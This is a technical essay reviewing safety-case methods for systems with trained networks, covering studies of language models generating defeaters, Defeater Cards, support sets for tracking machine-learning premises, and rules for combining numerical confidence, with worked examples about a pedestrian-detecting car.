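In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) put 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They typically asked for the types of defeater or for a sample claim with a doubt about it. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. This shows that the model knew the notation, but not that it could find a gap in a real argument.

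*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on two real arguments. One concerned the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams. It had 61 claims and 103 defeaters written by human analysts. The other concerned the battery of a small drone and had 6 claims and 20 defeaters. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no information about the system, and compared the defeaters it produced with the analysts' own. In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third.

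GPT-3.5 missed 17 defeaters, and the researchers found that it had struggled with doubts that challenged an implicit assumption. One claim about the collider relied on a 10 MHz signal to show whether the beam was allowed to continue. The analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another of similar frequency might be mistaken for it. GPT-3.5 did not question the choice of signal and suggested other ways the claim could fail.

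For the drone, the researchers also asked the model for additional doubts and judged five of the new ones reasonable. One was that the drone might drain its battery by repeatedly dodging obstacles such as birds. The team had not thought of this, although birds attack drones quite often. But the model also produced redundant and far-fetched doubts, including some about budgets.

*Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases* reports a later experiment in which Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues gave the model eight fragments of the collider argument and one from air-traffic control. They varied whether the prompt contained a worked example and background on the system. Two assessors rated the resulting doubts from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

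| Prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No example, no background | 4.72 |
| Example only | 2.94 |
| Background only | 4.00 |
| Example and background | 3.89 |

The best result was only "moderately reasonable". Background helped when there was no example but hurt when there was one, which is odd and may be chance, since there were only nine fragments.

The reference answers in this experiment also limit what a good score would show. Of the 20 human defeaters, 16 are rebutting, and most describe equipment that breaks or signals that arrive late. Even some labelled "undermining" are about a magnet that fails to activate. A model could match nearly all of them by listing equipment failures. Doubts about machine-learning premises are often about what a test result means, and this set contains hardly any of those.

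### Asking the developers

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, the collider's protection system and an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The developers who had written the arguments confirmed 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

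In a talk also titled *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) added results from a study in which eight practitioners used the tool. They put about 32% of the generated doubts into their assurance cases. Roughly 23% of the doubts came only from the practitioners and 30% only from the model. About 5% of the generated doubts were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

Viger argues that errors of this kind are fairly harmless, because an invented doubt leads to excessive caution, whereas an invented reassurance could lead to an accident. This is true of each suggestion on its own, but a team that has worked through 171 of them may wrongly conclude that it has considered everything.

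At least one of the 171 doubts concerns a learned component. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) quotes it from the cruise-control case. The doubt is that the effectiveness of a "black box" radar and machine-learning system is uncertain, because nobody has analysed its internal workings and its failures may therefore be impossible to predict. Reviewers scored each doubt from 0 to 2 on three points, and gave this one 2 for its reason, 1 for its description of the flaw and 0 for locating the flaw in the argument.

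Those scores seem fair, because the doubt applies to every neural network in every safety case and gives the team nothing to test. The team could test a more specific doubt, such as "Unless the system loses track of motorcycles in heavy rain". A search that produces only the general version shows that the case contains a network, but not what the argument assumes about it.

Rohlinger and colleagues also measured how well the two human reviewers agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The reviewers gave the same score to 42 of the 75 reasons behind the cruise-control doubts, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57%, because both reviewers gave the top score most of the time. Any percentage of doubts rated "good" may therefore depend a lot on who rates them.

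They propose to replace some of this judgement with a classifier, which they trained on the doubts that both reviewers had scored alike. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is the best possible. But the classifier learns to imitate human scores, and a doubt can be specific and well explained and still be wrong. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) would automate more of the process by using language models to review whole assurance cases. *Defeater Cards* (2026) also allows for automated review, with a field for whether a person or a tool reviewed the doubt.

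Graydon and Lehman of NASA are much more sceptical in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). They surveyed 14 publications, 8 of which described some test of effectiveness. Six of those 8 checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. The models may have seen these examples in training, and the examples are small compared with a real certification. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown that the approach works.

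They also question what a language model should be compared with. The usual comparison is with an unaided engineer, but if a model is useful because it has learned common patterns of doubt, a printed checklist of those patterns might work as well. Someone also has to supervise the model's output, and little is known about how well people do that. These are good objections, and the user study with eight practitioners answers them only in part, since it had no group with a checklist.

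### An experiment with planted premises

Hardly any of this research concerns learned components.

| Source | System | Doubts about a learned component? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs | operating system | none described |
| Diemert and colleagues | various, including autonomous vehicles | counts methods, not doubts |
| *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* | language model | yes |
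| Gohar and colleagues | mainly drones | one subtype, plus data drift |
| *CoDefeater* | collider, drone battery | no |
| Shahandashti and colleagues, 22 questions | none | no |
| Shahandashti and colleagues, nine fragments | collider, air-traffic control | no |
| Viger and colleagues | collider, cruise control | at least one |

None of these studies measures what share of a safety case's machine-learning premises a search finds, and no other study appears to. CoDefeater comes closest in design, but it counted doubts that the analysts had already written down.

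Researchers could measure this using an unpublished safety case for a learned component, so that no language model could have seen it. They would write out every premise they could find, then delete some of them. For example, they might delete 12 machine-learning premises, two of each of the six common types, and 12 ordinary ones, such as that owners have their brakes serviced. The argument would still depend on all 24.

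Reviewers would examine the case under one of four randomly assigned conditions: an ordinary review, an instruction to argue that the system is unsafe, a checklist, or a list of doubts from a language model. All reviewers would have the same number of hours. Judges who don't know which condition a reviewer had would count a premise as found only if the reviewer's doubt is specific enough to suggest a test, so "the network is a black box" would not count. They would also record how many doubts are unreasonable, because a reviewer could otherwise do well by objecting to everything.

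If a reviewer found 9 of the 12 ordinary premises but only 4 of the 12 about the network, that would suggest that machine-learning premises are harder to find. The researchers would need a fair number of reviewers to test this reliably. If the share of premises found varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, they would need about 17 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two methods at the usual 5% significance level. Four groups would need 68 people, several times as many as took part in the interviews.

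This design tests people who read someone else's argument. To test authors, the researchers could give several teams the same evidence and ask each to write its own safety case. Each team would then search its own case and another team's for gaps. If teams found more gaps in another team's case than its authors did, having written the case would be part of why people miss its gaps. Either way, the experiment could include only premises the researchers already knew about.

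On a real project nobody knows how many doubts there are to find, but two independent searches give a rough estimate. Biologists count fish the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. If one reviewer finds 10 doubts, another finds 8, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about 6 remain. This would give practitioners a better basis for deciding whether to keep searching than they have now. The estimate assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all doubts are equally easy to find. Two engineers who learned their trade on the same pedestrian detectors will tend to notice and miss the same doubts, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

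## Recording which claims depend on machine-learning premises

Teams forget doubts about their safety cases. Suppose a reviewer objects that nobody has tested the network in snow, and the team answers with winter recordings. By the time the makers install a new network, the reviewer may have left and the answer may be in a folder nobody opens. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid name three things that can challenge a safety case during a system's life: changes in regulation, new evidence and changes to the design. They add that many safety engineers struggle to keep their cases up to date. If a car's makers retrain its network several times a year, the design changes each time, and someone has to work out which claims the change affects.

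### Defeater Cards

In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar and colleagues propose a standard form for recording a doubt. They reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and related subjects, such as the documentation of AI models, and derived 16 criteria for a well-documented defeater. For example, the record should include how someone found the doubt, which version of the system it concerns and, if the team dismissed it, why. The resulting card has about two dozen fields, most of them under the headings what, why, who, when, where and how. Five fields matter most for machine-learning premises:

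- The tag is a keyword for filtering and searching, such as "data bias".
- The affected node is the claim or evidence that the doubt challenges.
- The underlying assumptions are beliefs that someone relies on when judging whether the doubt is plausible, for example about how representative the data are.
- The trigger is an event that makes the doubt relevant, such as a software update or drift in a sensor.
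- The residual risk is whatever remains after the team has dealt with the doubt.

Gohar and colleagues complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". A card with spaces for a trigger and a component makes it harder to be that vague. They tried the card on two systems, a small drone and a program built from DNA molecules, and published twelve more cards from seven systems. They have not yet studied how other people use the cards, so nobody knows whether the cards help teams maintain their safety cases better.

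### A drone that avoids other aircraft

The drone in their example flies beyond its pilot's line of sight and must avoid other aircraft by itself. The affected claim is that its detect-and-avoid system reliably identifies and classifies all nearby airborne hazards. The system combines radar, optical sensors and ADS-B, the radio signals aircraft use to report their positions. The doubt is that these sources sometimes disagree, for example when something partly hides an aircraft or clutter interferes with the radar. The system's confidence then drops, and it alternates between "avoid" and "ignore". According to the card, the problem appeared in 15% of 100 test missions, and in two of eight test flights it delayed the drone's evasive action.

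The safety argument depended on several sensors being more reliable than one. According to the card, poorly calibrated sensors can make correlated errors, which get worse when the system combines them. The only entry under "underlying assumptions" is "Sensor noise distributions are stationary across environments." This means that each sensor's random errors follow the same pattern wherever the drone flies, whether the sky is overcast or the sun is low.

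This assumption is about the sensors and their surroundings, so it is not a machine-learning premise. The low sun makes it false, and a camera pointed at the sun would be just as noisy even if engineers used hand-written rules to combine the sensor readings.

If the part that estimates confidence is a trained network, though, a related machine-learning premise is that the confidence score still tracks correctness when the noise changes. The card doesn't say whether that part is a trained network, but it lists machine-learning perception among the reviewers' areas of expertise. It comes close to stating the premise about the score under "rationale", where it describes the score as an unreliable proxy for detection quality. An engineer who searched only the assumptions would find the statement about noise and miss the one about the score, which is the one to recheck after retraining.

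The entry about noise also seems to be in the wrong place. The field is meant for beliefs behind the doubt, but stationary noise is an assumption of the safety argument. The doubt arises because the noise is not stationary.

The listed mitigation is to limit the movement of the gimbal, the mount that turns the camera, so that the camera never points too close to the sun. This keeps the drone out of one situation in which the assumption is false, but doesn't make the assumption true. The limits don't help with partial cloud, hidden aircraft or radar clutter, which the card also mentions, and some drones can't have the limits. The card supports the mitigation with 50 repeated flights in changing light, but these provide little evidence about clutter. It lists missed aircraft and the failure of several sensors at once as residual risks, and its status is "open", which seems right. With the gimbal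 limited, the camera may also fail to see an aircraft that approaches from the direction of the sun, and this new doubt deserves its own card.

The card links the doubt to claim C3.2, but the accompanying text links it to G1.2, which is worded slightly differently. A human reader can resolve this inconsistency, but software that followed the link might mark the wrong claim as doubtful.

### Tagging the premises

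A team fills in a card only when someone has a doubt. When the network changes, the team also needs to find the premises that nobody has questioned, so the claims themselves need tags. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (Denney and Pai, 2018) describes AdvoCATE, a program that can store these tags. Its users attach attributes to the nodes of a GSN diagram and write queries that find every node with a given attribute. One query finds each goal with the attribute "regulation" and the argument beneath it, which is useful to a regulator. A team with a new network needs to search in the other direction, from the tagged premises up to the claims that rest on them.

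The following procedure combines parts of several published methods, but the combination is unpublished and nobody has tested it on a real safety case.

1. Write the warrant of each step as a claim. For the step from C4 (no misses in 3,000 recordings) to C2 (fewer than 1 miss in 1,000), the warrant is that the recordings match the traffic on the road (C5a) and that no other difference between them matters much to the network (C5b). Assurance 2.0 would make these side-claims.
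2. Attach at least one "unless" to each warrant, as in eliminative argumentation. For C5b, this could be "unless the network misses more pedestrians in snow".
3. Tag each premise about trained networks as a measurement, a transfer assumption or a regularity. The replacement test helps to find them.
4. Pass the tags upward to the claims that depend on those premises.
5. Give each tagged premise a trigger for review, as on a Defeater Card.

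The right trigger depends on the kind of premise.

| Tag | Events that should trigger a review |
|---|---|
| Measurement | any change to the network, or to the hardware and software that run it |
| Transfer assumption | the same changes, or a change in where and when the car drives |
| Regularity | a new type of network or training method, or a counterexample from any similar network |

A regularity still holds after ordinary retraining, but evidence from someone else's network can refute it. If another company reports that its detector misses people in winter coats, a team that relies on the claim "networks of this type find people in winter coats" has to re-examine it, even though the team's own car hasn't changed.

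Here is part of a card for the doubt about snow, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tag | machine-learning premise, transfer assumption |
| Affected node | C5b |
| Description | unless the network misses more pedestrians in snow |
| Underlying assumption | snow is common enough in the operating domain to affect the overall miss rate |
| Trigger | a new network, a new camera, or sales in a colder country |
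| Mitigation | winter recordings, repeated for each new network |
| Residual risk | freezing fog, which is missing from the winter recordings |

The doubt depends on this assumption. If the car were sold only in places where it hardly ever snows, the team could dismiss the doubt without testing anything.

In the fourth step of the procedure, the simplest rule is to tag every claim that has a tagged premise anywhere beneath it, but this can tag too many claims. A claim may have two separate lines of support, only one of which involves the network. The team would then recheck a claim that is still well supported.

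### Support sets

Artificial intelligence researchers faced the same problem in the 1980s. A truth maintenance system is a program that records the reasons for another program's conclusions. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presents one that records the assumptions behind each conclusion. One application was finding faults in electronic circuits. A program predicts measurements by assuming that each component works. If a real measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one of the components behind that prediction must be faulty, so the program has to record which components each prediction depends on.

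A support set for a claim is a smallest set of premises that is enough to establish it. "Smallest" means that the set contains no premise it could do without, so a claim can have several support sets of different sizes. De Kleer's system stores these sets for every statement and makes sure that the collection has three properties:

- It is sound: each set is enough to derive the statement.
- It is complete: any other set of assumptions that is enough contains one of the stored sets.
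- It is minimal: no stored set contains another.

The system also discards any set whose assumptions contradict one another.

The team can use the support sets to work out the effect of a change. Let R be the set of premises that the team has lost. A claim survives if at least one of its support sets S contains no premise in R (S ∩ R = ∅).

The system builds the support sets from the bottom up. For a step that needs two statements, it combines each support set of the first with each support set of the second, then deletes any result that contains another. In de Kleer's example, x + y = 1 has the support sets {A, B} and {B, C, D}, and x = 1 has {A, C} and {D, E}. Together they imply y = 0. The four combinations are {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, D, E} and {B, C, D, E}. The system deletes the second because it contains the first, and the third because A, B and E contradict one another. That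 leaves {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E} as the support sets for y = 0. When a statement follows from two different steps, the system collects the sets from both and deletes the redundant ones in the same way.

The method suits safety cases because its rules have the same form as the steps in Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and colleagues already translate into a logic-programming language. De Kleer also has an equivalent of the side-claim. He makes a rule retractable by adding an assumption to its conditions, and withdraws the rule by contradicting that assumption. His basic system does not allow negated statements, so a team would have to treat a sustained defeater as the loss of the premise it attacks.

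### A second detector

Now suppose the makers add a radar detector with hand-written rules, and the car brakes if either the radar or the network detects a pedestrian. The radar has been through 300 test encounters without a miss. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, this supports a limit of 1 miss in 100 at 95% confidence, ten times weaker than the limit for the network.

C6, the claim that the car can fail in only two ways, needs new wording. The car now fails to brake only if both detectors miss the pedestrian, or if the brakes fail after a command. C3 (the brakes fail in fewer than 1 of 1,000 encounters) stays as it was. The radar adds four claims:

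- **C7:** the radar misses the pedestrian in fewer than 1 of 100 encounters.
- **C8:** the radar missed no pedestrian in 300 test encounters.
- **C9:** those test encounters represent operation, as far as the radar is concerned.
- **C10:** the car fails to brake in fewer than 11 of 1,000 encounters.

The two detectors can't both miss more often than either one misses. The team can therefore use the limit for the network, which gives 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002 and establishes C1, or the limit for the radar, which gives 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 and establishes C10. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 joint miss in 100,000, but this is valid only if the detectors' misses are independent, which is another machine-learning premise.

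C10 also follows from C1, because a car that fails in fewer than 2 of 1,000 encounters fails in fewer than 11. C10 therefore has two support sets. In this simplified case, which leaves out the labels and the independence of the recordings, the sets are as follows.

| Claim | Support sets | With a new, untested network |
|---|---|---|
| C2, the network's miss rate | {C4, C5a, C5b} | unsupported |
| C7, the radar's miss rate | {C8, C9} | supported |
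| C1, fewer than 2 failures in 1,000 | {C3, C4, C5a, C5b, C6} | unsupported |
| C10, fewer than 11 failures in 1,000 | {C3, C4, C5a, C5b, C6} and {C3, C6, C8, C9} | supported |

When the makers replace the network, the team loses C4 and C5b. C3 still holds because the brakes are the same, and C5a still holds because the recordings still match the traffic. C6 also holds if the makers haven't changed the software that combines the detectors. C2 keeps its wording, but "the network" now refers to one that nobody has tested, so the claim may well be true but has no evidence. C1 loses its support along with C2, while C10 still has its second support set.

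The team now knows how much it can still claim, and 11 failures in 1,000 is more than five times what C1 allows. If the makers decided to accept nothing weaker than C1, the radar doesn't justify putting the new network on the road. They can leave the old network in the cars until the new one has passed its tests.

In a more precise version of the procedure's fourth step, a claim depends on machine-learning premises if every one of its support sets contains at least one such premise. The simple rule would have tagged both C1 and C10, but only C1 meets this condition.

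### Evidence that arrives later

The team can run its 3,000 recordings through the new network in an afternoon, but collecting a winter's worth of data takes the whole season. Diemert and colleagues have a pattern for such arguments, used in the earlier example of the sorting routine and its missing proof. The person writing the argument lists all the evidence that would help to resolve a doubt, including items that don't exist yet, and writes a rule for how much confidence each combination of evidence would give.

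The larger example comes from air-traffic control. Controllers give each aircraft an identification code, and if two aircraft share a code, a controller's screen might show the altitude of the wrong aircraft. The safety case claims that no duplicate lasts longer than a tolerable time. One doubt is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use. The makers answer that the system will detect the duplicate in time, and they cite simulations among their evidence. But the simulations may have covered too few operating conditions.

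Two pieces of evidence address this last doubt. The makers wrote the simulation scripts from real operations, and an analysis that is not yet available will check whether the scripts cover the known hazardous scenarios. One inference rule allows only low confidence without that analysis, and another allows high confidence once it exists. The low confidence carries up to the claim that the makers have dealt with arriving aircraft, so they can't yet hold that claim with high confidence. A reader can trace this limit down the diagram to the missing analysis.

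For the new network in the car, the team might write two rules:

- If the network misses nobody in the 3,000 recordings, confidence in C2 is moderate.
- If it also does well during a winter in shadow mode, running in real cars without controlling them, confidence is high.

The first rule needs its own tag because it depends on the premise that retraining preserves behaviour. The rule gives moderate confidence before anyone has seen the new network in winter, which is reasonable only if the network fails in roughly the same conditions as its predecessor. The team should write that premise down under the rule.

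The pattern can also include counter-evidence. If a field trial reveals a miss, the team adds it, along with a rule for how much it lowers confidence.

Evidence about a sorting routine lasts longer than evidence about a network. A proof about the routine holds until the code changes, and there is little reason to change a routine that works. If the makers retrain the network every three months, no version will be in the car long enough for them to run it in shadow mode through a winter and then use the result. The second item of evidence will never be available, and confidence in C2 will never rise above moderate. The makers can update the network less often, or they can use last winter's results from an older network. If they use the older results, they need a new premise about how similar the two networks are, and another test to support it.

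### Premises without a tag

Tags can't mark a premise that nobody has written down. De Kleer's support sets are complete only relative to the rules supplied. If a rule leaves out a premise, the support sets will lack it too, and a claim can appear unaffected by a change that undermines it.

This could happen to C10. Radar can produce false alarms, perhaps from railings and parked cars, and a designer may let the network overrule the radar when it is confident that nobody is there. The car will then brake for a radar detection only if the network doesn't overrule it. The second support set therefore needs another premise, that the network rarely overrules a correct detection. Both support sets for C10 now contain a machine-learning premise, so C10 no longer survives the change of network. C6 has also become false, because an overruled detection is a third way to fail. If nobody notices, the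 team will rely on the radar as a backup just when it is least sure of the network.

The missing premise could also be in the tests. To save time, the testers may have used the old network to mark where people were in the radar recordings. C8 would then depend on the old network's accuracy, although it is worded as a claim about only the radar.

The team may find some of these premises by searching for doubts before the change. It can also check afterwards by repeating tests that the new network should not affect, such as the 300 radar encounters, in a car with the new network. If the car fails to brake for people whom the radar detects, something is missing from the argument.

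### Too many tags

The opposite worry is that every claim gets a tag, so engineers have to recheck the whole safety case after each update and the tags don't help them. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021), in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed existing methods for tracing the effects of a change and found them pessimistic, because they flag more parts of a safety case than the change affects.

Claims near the top will often have a tag. If a car has no radar, any claim about how reliably it brakes for pedestrians depends on the network, so a tag on C1 is correct but adds no information. Tags are more useful lower down, where the team can see which claims it doesn't have to recheck. Splitting claims and using support sets can both reduce the number to recheck. With C5 as a single claim and the simple rule for passing tags upward, a change of network would mean rechecking 5 of the 10 claims in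 the radar example (C1, C2, C4, C5 and C10). With C5 divided in two and the rule based on support sets, the number is 4 of 11. The reduction is small in such a small example, but C10 is one of the claims that no longer need rechecking, so the team can still make that claim while it rechecks the others.

A drawback of support sets is that their number can grow quickly. If a claim rests on 20 subclaims and each has two independent lines of support, the claim has 2²⁰ support sets, or about a million. De Kleer considers his system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, partly because contradictions rule out many combinations early. The premises of a safety case should rarely contradict one another, so a team can't rely on contradictions to keep the number down. But few claims in a safety case have more than one line of support, since each line costs money.

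Filling in the cards also takes time. The collider argument that researchers used to test language models had 103 defeaters. With two dozen fields per card, a full set would have about 2,500 entries. Gohar and colleagues accept that completeness takes effort, and they recommend starting with systems that change often and whose developers and maintainers are different people. A car with a frequently retrained network meets at least the first condition.

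### Defeater hacking

Teams can also make a safety case look stronger than it is by omitting, misclassifying or selectively including doubts, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". For example, a team might open and close twenty cards on trivial problems but have none for the doubt about snow.

Misclassification is the most tempting of these with machine-learning premises. Each tag commits the team to more testing whenever the network changes, so a team that is short of time benefits from leaving it off. It can do this without lying, by keeping C5 as a single claim that the test encounters represent operation, recording it as a fact about the environment and supporting it with traffic statistics. Without the tag, nobody will recheck how the network behaves in snow after the next update, even though every sentence in the safety case may be defensible.

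Gohar and colleagues suggest criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and past failures for new doubts, and third-party assessment. They also want the team to record why it dismisses each doubt, so that an auditor can disagree.

The records allow two more checks. An auditor can compare the dates of the network updates with the dates on the cards. If the makers have changed the network four times and a card with the trigger "a new network" has no entry since the first change, the team has not been following its own procedure. An outsider could also take a random sample of the untagged premises and imagine replacing the network for each one. If 3 out of 20 need a tag, then about 30 out of 200 untagged premises in the safety case probably do, though with such a small sample the number could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 75.

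## Confidence arguments and numerical confidence

A tag shows that a claim depends on how a network behaves, but not how firmly anyone should believe the claim. Assurance 2.0 puts the reasons for believing it in the safety case's main argument, under the side-claims. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed moving them out of the main argument and into a separate one.

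### A second argument

Hawkins and colleagues complain that safety case writers mix reasoning about how the design reduces risk with reasoning about why a reader should trust the evidence. Writers then include anything that might be relevant to safety, and the argument becomes so long that gaps are hard to see. Hawkins and colleagues propose limiting the safety argument to claims about the system and its parts, each with a direct role in controlling a hazard. A separate confidence argument explains why readers should believe the safety argument.

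Assurance claim points connect the safety argument to the confidence argument. Each is a named black rectangle on a link in the GSN diagram, and it leads to one piece of the confidence argument. The link may run from a claim to its subclaims, to context such as a list of hazards, or to evidence. With each link, the author asserts that the subclaims, context or evidence are good enough for their purpose.

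The confidence argument has to persuade a sceptical reader that there are grounds for this assertion, and that the team has identified the remaining gaps in its knowledge, called assurance deficits, and can accept them. The team can accept a deficit if counter-evidence is unlikely to exist there, or if the safety argument hardly depends on it. In an insulin pump example, one deficit is that a word processor may have corrupted the design document. The team answers that nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document anyway.

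For the pedestrian test, the safety argument would show C2 (the network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians) with only the test report beneath it. C4, the claim that the network missed nobody in 3,000 encounters, describes a test and not the car, so it belongs inside the report. An assurance claim point on the link leads to the rest:

- **The result is trustworthy:** the testers ran the network that is in the car, and the labels are accurate.
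- **The result is appropriate for C2:** the encounters are independent, the recordings match the traffic (C5a), and no other difference between the recordings and the road matters much to the network (C5b).
- **Assurance deficit:** no recording shows freezing fog.

The team could accept this deficit because similar networks have coped with ordinary fog. It could also point out that only 1 encounter in 100,000 happens in freezing fog, so a network that missed everyone in it would add 0.01 in 1,000 to the miss rate. The first answer relies on a regularity, while the second relies on weather and traffic records and holds for any network.

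### What readers overlook

With a separate confidence argument, someone who wants to know how the car avoids hitting people can read C1, C2, C3 and the test report in a minute. An auditor can also look for links that have no confidence argument. But a manager who reads only the safety argument won't see C5b. All the machine-learning premises behind C2 are in the confidence argument, so C2 appears to follow directly from a test.

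Side-claims put C5b next to the step that depends on it, and eliminative argumentation makes the doubts hard to overlook, but the diagram gets larger. If every test result comes with a dozen doubts about labels and software versions, a reader may lose track of how the design controls the hazards, and may miss a hazard that it doesn't control.

Hawkins and colleagues concede that a large safety case may not have room for a confidence argument at every link, and they would start with the claims that reduce the most risk. Safety case writers still have to choose which links to cover, and they will be tempted to skip steps that seem obvious, as C5b may.

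The structure also starts from the grounds for believing each assertion, which may encourage authors to collect favourable evidence. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice and has teams look for ways the system may not be safe. He now expects more from a better process than from new notations. The evidence for separating the arguments is thin, since the 2011 paper reports only preliminary experience of clearer and shorter safety arguments. A team could get most of the benefit of both layouts by keeping C5b in the main argument as a side-claim and moving its support to the confidence argument.

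### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

A written confidence argument ends in a judgement such as "sufficient". Some researchers want a number as well, usually the subjective probability that a claim is true. An engineer with 90% confidence in C2 thinks there is a 90% chance that the network's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. This is a different quantity from the 95% statistical confidence of the test.

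In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby gave two rules for carrying confidence values up through an argument. Doubt here means 1 minus confidence, and the side-claim counts as one of the claims.

- Product rule: the confidence in the parent claim is conf(A) × conf(B) × …
- Sum-of-doubts rule: the doubt about the parent claim is at most doubt(A) + doubt(B) + …

The product rule assumes that the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't, because the probability that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities of being false. Both rules assume that the parent claim follows if all the claims are true.

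Suppose the team's confidence is 0.95 in C2, 0.99 in C3 (the brakes) and 0.98 in C6 (only two ways to fail). The product rule gives 0.922 for C1, and the sum-of-doubts rule gives at least 0.92. The results differ more when there are many weak claims. With five subclaims and a side-claim, all at 0.90, the product rule gives 0.53 and the sum-of-doubts rule gives at least 0.40.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the independence problem with a computer that has to keep its tasks separate in time and in memory. A single operating system kernel may enforce both kinds of separation. If the claim for each kind has a confidence of 0.9 and depends only on the kernel, the two claims are true or false together, so the probability that both are true is 0.9, whereas the product rule gives 0.81. When a step needs all its claims to be true, ignoring a shared premise therefore makes the estimate too cautious.

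A bigger problem is that calculated confidence falls as the argument gains levels. If every step has three subclaims and a side-claim, and each claim at the bottom has confidence 0.99, the product rule gives 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, 0.53 after three and 0.08 after four. The sum-of-doubts rule gives zero after four. A team that splits its argument more finely and supplies more evidence may therefore appear to know less.

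Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use, though they keep them for some steps, such as one from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) about taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. For other steps, the rule now depends on why there are several subclaims:

- If the subclaims cover separate hazards or conditions, the team takes an average weighted by each one's share of the risk. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%.
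- If the subclaims give different kinds of support for the same claim, the team multiplies the doubts. Testing might give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis 90%. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%.
- If the two kinds of support largely overlap, the team uses the higher of the two confidences, here 95%.

The team then multiplies the result by its confidence in the side-claim. If it is 90% confident that testing and static analysis are different enough to be independent, the 99.5% drops to about 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. This can't be right, because the test results still count as evidence when the side-claim is false. If confidence falls back to 95% in that case, the overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

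### Two arguments that share a premise

Multiplying doubts can make a safety case look much stronger than it is. Suppose the team has two arguments for C2, one from the 3,000 recordings and one from trials with dummies on a test track. An argument fails if any of its premises is false, and the team thinks each has a 0.1 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

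0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

But the testers did all this work in summer. Both arguments rely on the premise that the network finds people in winter coats about as well as people in summer clothes. Suppose this premise has a 0.08 chance of being false, in which case both arguments fail. If it is true, each argument can still fail for reasons of its own, with probability q. Each argument's total chance of failing is still 0.1, so

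0.08 + 0.92q = 0.1, and q = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 0.022.

If these other reasons are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is

0.08 + 0.92q² ≈ 0.08 + 0.0004 ≈ 0.08.

This is eight times the first answer. C2 may still be true when both arguments fail, but the team would have no good reason to believe it.

The mistake also affects what the team does next. The team could add a third argument, say from a summer trial in another city, which also has a 0.1 chance of failing and relies on the same premise. It could instead film in winter, which might reduce the chance that the premise is false from 0.08 to 0.01.

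| Option | Chance that all arguments fail, by multiplying doubts | Chance allowing for the shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the two arguments | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| Add a third argument from summer | 0.001 | 0.080 |
| Film in winter | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The third argument barely reduces the risk, and no number of further summer arguments could bring it below 0.08. Multiplying the doubts would nevertheless make the two improvements look equally good.

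Hawkins and colleagues had recommended checking whether several lines of argument share an assurance deficit. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating the calculation under different assumptions about overlap. For the two summer arguments, confidence is 0.99 if they are independent and 0.90 if they overlap completely, a large enough difference to justify a closer look. Reviewers can find the overlap by comparing support sets, because the premise about winter coats would appear in both with a machine-learning tag, but neither precaution helps if nobody has written that premise down.

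### A proof that would not go through

A team can expose some unwritten premises by trying to prove its argument formally. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, did this for a network that draws a rectangle around each pedestrian in an image. Developers usually score such rectangles by their overlap with the labelled ones. A high-scoring rectangle can still leave someone's arm outside, and the car may treat that space as free road. Cheng and colleagues count a detection as safe only if the network's rectangle completely contains the labelled one.

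They don't retrain the network to meet this standard. They measure how much each rectangle in the training data would have to grow, and then enlarge every rectangle in operation by the largest factors found. In their example, these are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. The first version of their argument had two premises:

- **E1:** the training data are a faithful approximation of the operating domain.
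- **E2:** in the training data, the enlarged rectangles always cover the labels.

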